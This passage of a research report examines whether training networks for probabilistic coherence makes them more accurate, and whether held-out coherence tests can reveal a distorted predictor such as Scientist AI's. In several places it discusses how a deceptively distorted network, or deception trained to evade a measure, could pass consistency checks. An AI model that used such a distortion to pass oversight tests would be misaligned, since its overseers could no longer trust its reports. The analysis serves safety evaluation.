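The proof treats the two answers as the coordinates of a point on a plane. The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. The shortest path from an incoherent point to that line meets it at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving the point to the line along this path reduces its squared distance to each outcome by the square of the distance moved, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With more questions, the coherent answers fill a solid shape with outcomes at its corners, and moving to the nearest coherent point reduces the squared distance to every outcome by at least the square of the distance moved.

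Conditional questions complicate the geometry because the product rule makes the set of coherent answers curved. In their version, Paleka and colleagues handle these questions by not scoring a conditional forecast if its condition does not come true.

The theorem and the experiment are compatible because the guarantee covers the total over all the linked questions, and any single answer may get worse. In the example, if the claim is true, its squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.16, and the whole improvement comes from the negation. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the original question, and the experiment's Brier scores cover only those answers. If GPT-4o mini was worse at answering negated questions, averaging them in could have made its forecasts on the original questions less accurate even while the total over each pair improved.

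ArbitrageForecaster also guarantees an improvement in the log score rather than the squared error. Its adjustment maximizes a bettor's profit under a logarithmic rule, so the total log score improves in every outcome, but the squared error may not. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.01 to a claim and 0.50 to its negation. The nearest coherent pair is 0.255 and 0.745, but ArbitrageForecaster's adjustment averages in log-odds and gives about 0.09 and 0.91. If the claim is true, the total squared error is 1.23 for the original forecasts, 1.11 for the nearest pair and 1.65 for the log-odds average.

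Even where the theorem applies, the guaranteed gain is small because it depends on the square of the distance the answers move. Mistral Small 3.2 had the least coherent answers in Andrews and Sarkar's comparison, and on a typical stock and date, at least one of its 14 answers had to move by about 0.2 to make the set coherent. The theorem therefore guarantees a drop of at least 0.04 in the total squared error, or about 0.003 in the Brier score. The gap between the best and worst Brier scores was 0.019. For GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed gain is a few ten-millionths. Most of the difference between good and bad forecasters comes from differences among coherent sets of answers, which the theorem does not address.

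Finally, the theorem applies to a move to the nearest coherent answers, which training does not necessarily make. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 is as coherent as 0.6 and 0.4, but its total squared error is 0.02 if the claim is true and 1.62 if it is false. If a network stored each answer as a separate number, and training reduced the squared residual of this one pair in small steps, the answers would end at 0.6 and 0.4. In a real network the answers share weights, so the same steps can end at a different coherent pair and can also change the answers to thousands of other questions.

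### Training on outcomes instead

The opposite experiment is to train a model for accuracy and measure how its coherence changes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 forecasting questions they generated from news articles. A typical question asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. The model gives its best guess and a probability that the guess is right. The reward combines a point for a correct guess with a version of the Brier score, and does not include consistency. They also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website, and named the resulting model OpenForecaster.

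Training improved both accuracy and calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies). On the researchers' own test questions, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. They then ran it through the ten consistency tests of Paleka and colleagues, on questions that resolve as late as 2028. Measured by guaranteed profit, violations fell on nine of the ten laws:

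- Violations of the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A or than B fell by 75%.
- Total-probability violations fell by 18%, and product-rule violations by 15%.
- Negation violations rose by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063.
- The average over all ten laws fell by 15%.

The paper's main text gives a larger overall improvement, 44%, which doesn't match these detailed results. By a second measure, based on statistical noise, the average fell by only 4%, and violations of the rule for "A or B" also rose.

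A forecaster who gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation has a violation of 0.043, and one who gives about 0.74 and 0.5 has a violation of 0.063. So the trained model was the better forecaster, but it violated one of the simplest laws of probability noticeably more.

A network that matched the posterior on every question would pass every coherence test, but before it reaches that point, it can become more accurate and less coherent. Suppose the posterior gives a claim 0.6, and a network answers 0.8 for the claim and 0.2 for its negation. These answers are wrong but coherent, since they sum to 1. If training corrects the first to 0.6 and leaves the second alone, the network becomes more accurate but now has a residual of 0.2. Something like this may have happened to OpenForecaster. Nearly all of its training questions asked for a short answer, such as a name, instead of a yes or no, so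 it got little practice at judging both a statement and its negation. Chandak and colleagues report the regression without explaining it.

The result also limits what a developer can conclude from a failed test. A developer who compared the two versions by their negation residuals alone would choose the less accurate one.

### Training on coherence without correct answers

Several groups now train language models for coherence without giving them correct answers. They use the word in different senses, only some of which relate to the laws of probability.

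The most general proposal comes from Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They point out that ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when someone compares responses. A model may agree with one user that the flavouring MSG is harmful and with another that it is safe, and each reply can look reasonable by itself. They propose a consistency function that looks at several questions and answers together and gives, for example, 0 if they fit and −1 if they do not. Training can treat the function as a strict constraint, or it can add the function to the usual objective with a weight λ:

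objective = usual objective + λ × average consistency score.

A model that wrongly told every user that MSG is harmful would get a perfect consistency score, so the pressure to be accurate has to come from the usual training objective.

*Self-CTRL* (2026), by Pres, Ruis and colleagues, applies the idea to a model's explanations of itself. The model states a rule about its own behaviour, such as which requests it will refuse, and also responds to actual requests. The loss is low when the stated rule correctly predicts the response. Training can remove a mismatch by making the model refuse as its rule says, or by relaxing the rule to allow what the model already does. The researchers used both methods. Training the explanations raised the share of refusals that a separate auditing model could predict, from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour reduced failures on HarmBench, a collection of harmful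 requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%.

Those are large gains, and in the second case the model also became safer. But the consistency score would have risen just as much if the rules had been changed to match the behaviour. The behaviour improved because the stated rules were better than the behaviour and the researchers held the rules fixed. With a bad rule, the same training would have made the behaviour worse. As in the valve example, the residual between two answers doesn't show which one is correct.

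A simpler form of coherence is agreement among repeated answers to the same question. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* trains a model to prefer its consistent answers over its inconsistent ones, using new problems that come without solutions. On two collections of mathematics problems, this worked about as well as training on correct answers. It presumably works because a mathematics problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so correct attempts agree more often than mistaken ones do. But if a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, this training will reinforce the mistake.

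In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a pretrained model, so a set is coherent if each answer is easy to predict from the others. This is different from obeying the laws of probability. In their example, suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is the most popular choice for burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is the most popular for fries, but only 17.5% of people choose both. Mayonnaise twice is the most coherent pair of answers and the most likely to be entirely right, but anyone scored on each answer separately would do better with mustard and ketchup. All these probabilities come from one joint distribution, so they would pass every coherence test in this report's sense.

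Their main theoretical result is that maximizing this kind of coherence favors simple explanations, because a predictable set of answers takes fewer bits to describe. Simple explanations tend to generalize. They prove that the more coherent a set of answers is, the closer its accuracy on a labelled sample must be to its accuracy overall. This also means that a highly coherent set of answers that gets the labelled sample wrong will be wrong nearly everywhere else. The link between coherence and truth comes from the labelled sample and the model's pretraining text.

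In their experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters answered 100 school mathematics problems and then revised its answers over 40 rounds, using its other current answers as examples. Averaged over 100 runs with the best setting, accuracy on those same 100 problems rose from 25% to 36%. The average of each run's best round was 46%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. The model's developer reports 44% on the same collection with different prompts, so the procedure may mostly have recovered an ability the model already had.

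In early runs of the same experiment, the answers sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set with high coherence and low accuracy. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the original model. They also saw responses become unnatural after many rounds, and they warn that optimizing coherence too hard could do unlimited damage to accuracy on subjects that the labelled data barely cover. Rare harms would be one such subject.

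In another experiment relevant to hidden distortions, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and for solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A very small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But when they measured how much more probable the model found a group of about five related solutions together than separately, the honest groups scored higher. Their explanation resembles the argument that a distortion is hard to keep consistent. They also suggest that optimizing for plausibility across many related contexts amounts to being truthful. That seems too strong, because the predictor that coherently describes a slightly safer plant is a counterexample. GPT-5 wrote its deceptive solutions on request and was not trained against the measure, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that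 the measure might not detect deception trained to evade it.

### How far this applies to a GFlowNet-style network

All of these results come from language models. The inequality and the theorem apply to any network, but the correlations describe models that learned from an enormous amount of human text and were incoherent because of their limited abilities. Nobody had tried to reduce the residuals that Potash or Andrews and Sarkar measured. A correlation of 0.5 or 0.9 in such models therefore can't be used to estimate the correlation in a network whose residuals are its training loss.

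Some of the differences favour the GFlowNet. ArbitrageForecaster had no access to outcomes, so it could only average one uncertain forecast with another. In a GFlowNet, consistency carries information from the true rewards back to the earlier steps, so enforcing it improves accuracy in the parts of the graph that training visits. But the same training can break the correlation between consistency and accuracy. In the small example graph, the collapsed network had the lower loss on its own paths but the larger error.

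Scientist AI's Predictor would fall between the two cases. Like the language models, it would answer questions in ordinary language, but for a small set of recorded facts it would have an anchor as firm as a GFlowNet's reward. For rare harms it would have almost no anchor and would depend on consistency with its other answers, much as ArbitrageForecaster does. An inference network also answers in a single pass, so it cannot work through the linked questions first, whereas most of the models Potash tested wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer.

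None of these studies measured the correlation between residuals and errors in the same network before and after training it on a probabilistic consistency loss. Potash's questions would suit such an experiment because their exact answers are known and computing the residuals requires no labels. If the correlation stayed near 0.5 after training, a small residual would still be some evidence of accuracy. If it fell towards zero while the residuals shrank, training would have made the residuals uninformative about accuracy.

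## Does coherence learned on some questions carry over to held-out ones?

Coherence training usually carries over to new examples of the laws it enforced. In one set of experiments, it also partly carried over to a new wording and to a law outside the training. How far it carries over matters because developers can no longer learn much from the residuals that training reduced, so they will want to test on other questions, which can differ from the training questions in several ways.

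### Five ways for a question to be new

Suppose a developer trains a network so that its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to one. A typical training pair is "the Rhine is longer than the Elbe" and "it is not the case that the Rhine is longer than the Elbe". A held-out query family can differ from these pairs in five ways, listed roughly from most to least similar to the training pairs.

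| What is new | Example of a held-out test |
|---|---|
| The instances | The same two sentences about the Danube and the Loire |
| The wording | "It is false that the Rhine is longer than the Elbe" |
| The subject | A claim that one compound is more toxic than another, and its negation |
| The law | "The Rhine is longer than the Elbe" and "the Elbe is shorter than the Rhine" should get the same probability |
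| The number of linked statements | A network that gives 0.9 to "the Rhine is longer than the Elbe" and 0.9 to "the Elbe is longer than the Thames" must give at least 0.8 to "the Rhine is longer than the Thames" |

The order is only a guess about how networks generalize. A network might do better with an unfamiliar subject than with an unfamiliar phrase, and a single test can be new in several ways.

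### Improving one law with a prompt

Developers can train on only a finite number of laws, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr asked in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* whether making a model more consistent on one law would make it more consistent on the rest. They used prompts as a simple stand-in for training. One prompt told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and then answer both together. Another told them to rewrite each question in a standard form and answer that version. The table gives the share of tests with a violation above 0.2.

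| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

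The negation prompt helped with negation but made paraphrase violations more common in both models. The paraphrase prompt didn't help with paraphrases. Fluri and his co-authors call this a small bit of evidence that improving on one check need not improve the others. Under the negation prompt, GPT-4 had only five more violations on the 104 paraphrase tests and five more on the 51 Bayes tests. Prompting is also a weak substitute for training, because a prompt gives the model a procedure for one law, whereas training changes weights that all the answers share.

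### A prediction about where transfer stops

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained the weights after predicting how far the effect would reach. The paper proposes defining a language model's understanding by how little a bettor can win from it when the bettor can combine bets on only a limited number of statements. A level-2 bettor can combine bets on two linked statements, such as a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two question formats. A level-3 bettor can also combine bets on three, as in the example of the three rivers or a test of "A", "B" and "A and B". A model's incoherence at level k is the largest guaranteed profit, per unit staked, that a level-k bettor can make. If that profit is at most ε, the model understands the vocabulary to degree (k, ε).

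A computer can check for incoherence at a fixed level in polynomial time, but checking full coherence is NP-complete. Dragonevskiy concludes that any limited system can be coherent only up to some level, and predicts that a model trained against level-k bettors will be coherent on new instances of patterns up to level k, but not at level k + 1.

The theory only partly supports this prediction. As the earlier example of A, B and C showed, success on pairs doesn't guarantee success on triples. But a network trained on pairs could still succeed on triples, and any particular triple is easy to check. The prediction is therefore an empirical guess about how networks generalize.

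Another theorem in the paper gives a reason to expect incoherence across different wordings of a question. Suppose half of a training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it, and each prefers a different style. A model that predicts this text perfectly will treat the style of a question as evidence about who is writing. It might give the claim a probability of 0.60 in one style and 0.40 in the other, so a bettor who buys a ticket at the lower price and sells one at the higher price gains 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not remove this difference. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that the model's behavior is sensible for predicting text. It is still wrong for answering questions, because the user's phrasing is not evidence about the claim.

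### Measuring before training

In the first experiment, E-A0, Dragonevskiy measured four models without training them: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. Each model answered 9,360 queries in three Russian and English question formats. The queries were built from 600 groups of linked statements, some fictional and some about real rivers, mountains and capitals.

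Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to end the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model. All the medians were below it, at 0.024, 0.000 and 0.0001 for the Qwen models in order of size, and 0.019 for SmolLM3. Dragonevskiy accepted that result for the registered measure but continued with new targets, because a later breakdown found large violations that the median did not reflect.

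Many of these depended on the format. A bettor who traded the same claim between a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question made an average of 0.151 from the smallest Qwen model, 0.021 from the middle one and 0.064 from the largest. Others depended on the subject. On negation and paraphrase tests, the median profit from the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.000 for capitals and for people's ages, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. The maximum on these tests is 0.5, which a model reaches by, for example, giving probability 1 to both a claim and its negation. The same network can therefore satisfy a law almost perfectly on one subject and violate it almost as badly as possible on another, so passing on one held-out subject is weak evidence that it will pass on the next.

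### Coherent but uninformative

In experiment E-A1, Dragonevskiy trained the smallest Qwen model for 1,000 steps, with four random seeds per group. The control group was trained only to answer factual questions. The other group's loss also included the profit of the best level-2 bettor, covering negation and the same claim in two formats. E-A1b repeated the experiment with ten seeds per group and an anchor. The first four rows of the table give guaranteed profits.

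| | Untrained | E-A1 control | E-A1, bettor | E-A1b control | E-A1b, bettor and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Same claim in two formats (mean) | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity, not trained (mean) | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Conjunction, not trained (mean) | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 | not reported | not reported |
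| Accuracy on held-out facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72–73% | 95% | 70% | 94% | 91% |

In E-A1 the negation residuals nearly vanished, but in two of the four runs, accuracy fell to chance on chains of comparisons, where the model has to infer that A is larger than C from A > B and B > C. Dragonevskiy found that the model could collapse in two ways, either answering 0.5 to everything or giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

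The bettor makes no profit from coherent answers, even if they are wrong or uninformative. Only the loss on factual questions favoured correct answers, and in half the runs it wasn't enough to produce them. The runs differed only in their random seeds, but the best one had a negation profit of 0.006 and 85.5% accuracy on facts.

The anchor in E-A1b is a penalty of 0.5 × (p − t)², where p is the model's answer and t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. It applies to the real-world statements in the bets and their negations, but not to the fictional ones, for which an answer near 0.5 is honest. Dragonevskiy also lowered the weight on the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3 in the main group. Eight of the ten runs met the stability criterion, and one of the other two missed it by a percentage point. Four further runs kept the weight at 1 and averaged 95% on the chains, so the lower weight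 doesn't explain the improvement.

The anchor may not be the only cause of this result, though. E-A1b also added a rule for choosing checkpoints based on factual accuracy and the two trained kinds of incoherence, and this rule would tend to reject collapsed checkpoints.

In an ablation in E-A3, the anchor without the bettor reduced the median negation profit from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the bettor reduced it to 0.0015. Across formats, the anchor alone did not reduce the mean profit, which was 0.137 compared with 0.116 for the control group. Only the bettor's term reduced it, to 0.041. The anchor alone therefore improved one two-statement law but not another, so a developer can't assume that progress on negation will carry over to other two-statement laws.

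For comparison, Dragonevskiy also moved the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on negation pairs but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs that stated the same claim twice.

### Which gains carried over

Coherence carried over most clearly to new instances. In E-A1b, the median negation profit on statements absent from training was almost 200 times lower than in the control group. But these statements came from the same sentence templates as the training data, so this is the easiest kind of held-out test.

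The transitivity result contradicts the prediction. Transitivity links three statements and the training used only pairs, yet it improved in all ten runs of E-A1b, with violations falling below the untrained model's level. The improvement over that model was tiny, from 0.0036 to 0.0015, because the untrained model rarely broke this law. Most of the benefit came from the bettor's term preventing the rise to 0.020 that training on facts alone caused.

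Dragonevskiy says that conjunction, the other three-statement law, did not change by more than noise, and counts this in favour of the prediction. That seems too generous, because the two laws followed the same pattern in E-A1, the only experiment with figures for both. Neither improved on the untrained model, but both did better than the control group, and for conjunction the gap (0.118 against 0.069) is larger than the spread between seeds. Depending on the comparison, the bettor's term either protected both laws or improved neither. These experiments also barely test another part of the prediction, transfer between different laws at the same level, because the bettor's term trained both two-statement laws together.

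Dragonevskiy attributes transfer to shared vocabulary rather than to the form of the law. The transitivity tests used the same comparisons as the negation pairs, so a network that had learned to treat "longer than" consistently in pairs might also do so in triples. If this is right, an unfamiliar subject could be a harder test than an unfamiliar law. The experiments didn't test that, since nearly all the evaluation questions came from the training templates.

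Dragonevskiy tested a new Russian phrase for negation, equivalent to "it is false that", where training had used "it is not the case that". The test used Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, after six runs with the bettor and anchor had reproduced the main results. The median profit was 0.0052 with the new phrase, about 24 times lower than the control group's 0.126, and 0.0000076 with the familiar one. What the network had learned about negation depended only partly on the exact words. A developer who tested only the familiar phrase would have underestimated the incoherence on the new one by a factor of nearly 700.

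Changing the phrase made almost no difference for models trained with the anchor alone (0.118 before and 0.128 after). Dragonevskiy takes this as evidence against a superficial trick, but these models had much less coherence to lose.

Work since Fluri and his co-authors' experiment has shown that changing the weights can spread coherence to questions outside the training set, including some that link more statements than the training questions do. We still have no reliable rule for predicting which ones. OpenForecaster, which was trained on outcomes rather than coherence, became more consistent on most laws but less so on negation.

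### Near-zero incoherence from overconfidence

Experiment E-A2 applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same settings and four seeds per group. Negation profit fell from 0.118 to 0.000, and cross-format profit fell from 0.059 to 0.030. However, one run collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. E-A3 tested either halving the bettor's weight or strengthening the anchor. No run collapsed with either change, but each setting had only two runs.

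E-A2 also replaced the exact bettor with a small network that had to find profitable bets itself. It was given, without labels, four genuine groups of linked statements and four decoys in which the claimed link was false. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine groups, up from about half. Training the smallest Qwen model against this network made it about as coherent as training it against the exact bettor. A learned bettor could eventually search for violations that its designers hadn't listed, but this one only chose among eight prepared groups.

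The measure has a more basic problem with the larger models. Dragonevskiy went back to the untrained models of E-A0 and scored the confidence of each answer, from 0 for a probability of 0.5 to 1 for a probability of 0 or 1. The largest Qwen model scored close to 1 almost everywhere, including on statements about fictional things, where there was nothing to be confident about. The smallest model scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

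Confidence of this kind makes most coherence tests easy to pass. A model that gives probability 1 to every statement passes the paraphrase test because both answers are 1. It passes the conjunction test because "A", "B" and "A and B" all get 1, and the transitivity test for the same reason. It fails only the negation test. The median across all these tests makes the model look coherent, because the passes outnumber the failures. Dragonevskiy therefore withdrew the simple interpretation that larger models are more coherent, and suspects that the cause is how developers fine-tuned this model family. SmolLM3 was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as it should be.

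A held-out family of tests must also be one that an uninformative network would fail. A network that answers yes to every question passes all transitivity and conjunction tests, so adding them makes a held-out set look more varied without ruling out such a network.

### Balance on states that a GFlowNet never visited

GFlowNets provide a different kind of evidence because, in a small enough space, researchers can compute every correct flow and compare it with the network's estimate. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Bengio (2024) used all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes in two colours. They held out about 10% of the graphs by choosing larger ones and also removing every graph that could be built from them, which makes a harder test than removing graphs at random.

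When the researchers trained networks directly on the correct flows or step probabilities, the networks generalized well to the held-out graphs. In some cases they matched the target distribution better than a GFlowNet that could explore every graph. This shows that the flows are learnable, but not that balance training finds them, because the researchers computed the training values from the whole space, including the held-out graphs, as they acknowledge. In a further experiment, networks fit the correct step probabilities more easily than those for shuffled rewards, and purely random values were the hardest to fit. This suggests that the flows are learnable because both the rewards and the way graphs grow into one another provide structure that a network can use.

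The result closest to a held-out coherence test came from networks trained with a balance loss on paths from a fixed collection of graphs. Construction can stop at any graph s in this space, so balance requires

F(s) × P(stop | s) = R(s).

The left side of the equation is the reward that the network implicitly predicts. On held-out graphs, this prediction was reasonable even when the network sampled from a badly wrong distribution. Balance at the stopping step therefore held approximately on states the network had never seen, and the errors lay in the other steps. A developer who tested only that equation would have accepted a bad sampler. The networks also sampled badly when no graphs were held out, so the choice of training paths was probably the cause. On simpler tasks with sequences and grids, the networks learned the distribution adequately.

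Training on most of the space does not guarantee transfer either. In *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025) trained a network to build sets of three elements from 32, but never let it choose element 1. Training could still cover the 90.6% of sets that lack element 1. The network failed to learn the target distribution because nothing in its training indicated how valuable element 1 was, while another network that explored freely succeeded. For a predictor, the equivalent would be a held-out question that depends on a fact absent from every training question.

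da Silva and colleagues also derived the first useful numerical guarantees for a GFlowNet's accuracy on new paths, using 30,000 sampled paths for each of several tasks. The new paths have to come from the same fixed distribution as the training paths, so these guarantees cover only new instances. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) adds that even this setting is unrealistic, because the training paths normally change with the network. The guarantees also become weaker for tasks with longer paths.

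Path length also matters when choosing a test, because small errors on tests of neighbouring steps can add up to a large error overall. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, prove that if every complete path has a log residual of at most c, the total variation distance from the target is at most 1 − e^(−2c). If only the single steps have residuals of at most c, and paths have up to L steps, the bound is 1 − e^(−2Lc). For c = 0.05 and paths of up to 20 steps, the first bound is about 0.10 and the second is about 0.86.

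Nobody can check every path, so Lei and colleagues give a version that works from samples. A tester draws some paths from the network and others from the correct distribution. If 1,000 paths from each all have residuals of at most 0.05, the total variation distance is at most 0.11 with 95% confidence. The paths from the correct distribution matter most. In the collapsed network from the earlier example, half of the correct paths run through the neglected state b, so ten of them would all miss it only about once in a thousand attempts. But a tester who could sample from the correct distribution would have little need for the GFlowNet, so the method suits only small problems or parts of larger ones.

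A failed test on an unvisited state can also make the network's sampling error look larger than it is. For example, if a tree has a million equally rewarded endpoints and the network gives one of them a millionth of its proper flow, the loss on that path is about 191, but the sampling distribution is off by only about one part in a million.

### Networks trained toward a posterior

The most direct evidence comes from statistics, where researchers train networks on simulated data to infer the hidden parameters behind an observation. These networks often fail on real data that looks unlike the simulations. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, added a consistency loss based on Bayes' rule, which can be rearranged as

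probability of the data = likelihood × prior / posterior.

The probability of an observation equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior. That probability doesn't depend on the parameter, so the ratio should be the same for every parameter value. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, with equal prior probability, and it lands heads. The correct posterior is 0.385 for fair and 0.615 for biased, which gives a ratio of 0.65 for both. A network that answers 0.5 and 0.5 gets a ratio of 0.50 for fair and 0.80 for biased. The loss is the variance of the ratio's logarithm across parameter values, which researchers can compute on real observations without knowing the true parameters.

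In a test with ten unknown parameters, the simulated training data were centred on zero, and the researchers added 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3. A standard network failed on observations centred on 2 or more. The network with the consistency loss stayed close to the exact posterior even for observations centred well beyond 3, far from both sets of training data.

That transfer is impressive, but it relies on a known likelihood, which gave every equation correct information from outside the network, much as the true reward does in a GFlowNet's final steps. Mishra and colleagues point out that the guarantee disappears if the network has to learn the likelihood too. The network could then give the coin's result the same likelihood under both hypotheses and return the prior as its posterior, which would make the loss zero even though it had ignored the data. Consistency training still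 improved their results when they added a loss to constrain the learned likelihood.

Later, *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) applied similar losses to choosing between statistical models, and *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) applied them to networks that keep learning from new data. All of these networks answer one kind of numerical question, so the held-out data contain only new instances of that question, however far from the training data, and never a new wording or a new law.

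None of these studies used some laws of probability to train a network toward a posterior and then measured its residuals on other laws. Dragonevskiy came closest to splitting the laws this way, but anchored training with true-or-false labels and used short template sentences and models of at most 7 billion parameters. There is no direct evidence on whether coherence would carry over in Scientist AI's Predictor, which would have few labels and no known likelihood on questions about rare harms.

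## When does a pass on held-out questions count as evidence?

A network may pass a held-out test for at least three reasons. Its answers may come close to fitting one joint distribution, and so also satisfy laws that training never enforced. The held-out law may follow mathematically from the trained laws, so the network could hardly have failed. Or the held-out questions may resemble the training questions so closely that the network handles them the same way. The developer learns much about the network's answers in general only in the first case, and even then the joint distribution may be wrong.

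Resemblance is a matter of degree, and a developer can gauge it by testing with questions that differ from the training data by varying amounts. Dragonevskiy found nearly 700 times more incoherence with an unfamiliar phrase for negation than with the familiar one, so much of the success with the familiar phrase must have depended on the wording. Implication is easier to handle because a developer can work it out with algebra before testing.

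### Laws that follow from other laws

Suppose training enforces the product rule for A and B in both orders:

Q(A) × Q(B | A) = Q(A and B)

Q(B) × Q(A | B) = Q(A and B)

We measure each residual as the logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side, and assume that neither exceeds e in size. Dividing one equation by the other cancels Q(A and B) and leaves Bayes' rule, Q(A) × Q(B | A) = Q(B) × Q(A | B). The log residual of Bayes' rule is therefore the difference between the two trained residuals, which is at most 2e in size. If e is 0.01, the two sides differ by at most about 2%. Honest and distorted networks would both pass, so testing Bayes' rule on A and B adds almost nothing to what the developer knew from the training loss.

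Other laws follow in the same way. The table applies if training has reduced the log residual of every law in the middle column to e or less.

| Held-out law | Trained laws that imply it | Largest possible log residual |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Product rule in both orders | 2e |
| Product rule for three statements | Product rule for two statements, used twice | 2e |
| Total probability | Product rule, negation, and Q(A) = Q(A and B) + Q(A and not B) | 3e |

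Three of the ten laws that Paleka and colleagues test imply the other seven, provided that the network gives probability 1 to statements that are true by logic alone. The three are paraphrase, the product rule, and the rule that the probability of "A or B" equals the probability of A plus that of "B and not A". Negation, for example, follows from applying the rule for "or" to A and "not A". If a developer trained on those three laws and held out the other seven, the held-out laws would test nothing new, as long as training covered the questions used in the derivations.

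The same law can also have different names. Andrews mentions a project that fine-tuned language models to obey a "martingale property", which requires today's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts one expects to make after the next piece of evidence. If that evidence is whether z is true, this property is the law of total probability. The same law requires the Scientist AI Predictor's direct answer to match its slower answer through the Explainer. Scientist AI's objective penalizes disagreement between these two answers, as Potash points out, so a total-probability test would show much less about the Predictor than about models without such training.

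The algebra applies only where training has made the residuals small. If training enforces the product rule in just one order, a network can answer 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B given A and 0.20 for "A and B", which satisfy the rule, and also answer 0.5 for B and 0.9 for A given B. The last two multiply to 0.45 instead of 0.20, so Bayes' rule is off by a factor of 2.25. Training both orders separately against data is not enough either. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) explains that some networks learn to predict variables in every possible order, but their predictions in different orders do not necessarily agree. Training a network to approximate the posterior also does not guarantee agreement. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives the example of TabPFN, which learns to approximate Bayesian predictions for tables of data but is not exactly coherent. The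 paper concludes that a method's Bayesian origins do not determine how incoherent its predictions will be.

Small residuals can also add up. Dragonevskiy proves a bound for chains of inference in which each step may lose up to δ more confidence than the laws of probability allow. If the other premises are certain, the network's confidence can fall by up to nδ over n steps. With δ = 0.01 and 20 steps, a network could assign probability 1 to the starting point and only 0.80 to a conclusion that follows from it. A test of the whole chain can therefore be informative even if training covered every kind of step in it.

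Before reserving a law for testing, a developer should calculate the largest residual a network could have on it while satisfying the trained laws. If that number is close to the trained residuals, the test is not worth running. If it is much larger, the network could have failed, so a pass counts as evidence.

### What a real pass rules out

Suppose the held-out law doesn't follow from the trained ones and the questions look nothing like the training data. The developer wants to distinguish four kinds of network. The starting shares and pass rates in this table are assumptions, and Bayes' rule gives the last column.

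| Kind of network | Share before the test | Chance of passing | Share after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, coherent in general | 50% | 0.9 | 82% |
| Honest, coherent only on the trained checks | 40% | 0.1 | 7% |
| Distorted, in a way that doesn't extend to the held-out questions | 5% | 0.3 | 3% |
| Distorted, in a way that does extend to them | 5% | 0.9 | 8% |

The pass is strong evidence that a network's coherence was not fitted only to the trained checks, since the share of such networks falls from 40% to 7%. But the total share of distorted networks rises slightly, from 10% to 11%, because the test eliminates a larger fraction of the honest networks than of the distorted ones. A held-out test can therefore measure coherence well without measuring honesty at all.

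How strongly a pass on held-out questions counts as evidence depends heavily on how often distortions extend to new questions, and good generalization makes this more likely. In the valve example, consistency training lowered the probability of a leak to match a false answer about injuries. If the network uses the same internal estimate of leaks for other answers, it will also understate repair costs, calls to the fire service and lost working days by matching amounts. It will then pass tests on those subjects even if training never covered them. The developer hoped to find that the network applies one joint distribution everywhere, but it can do this equally well with a distorted distribution.

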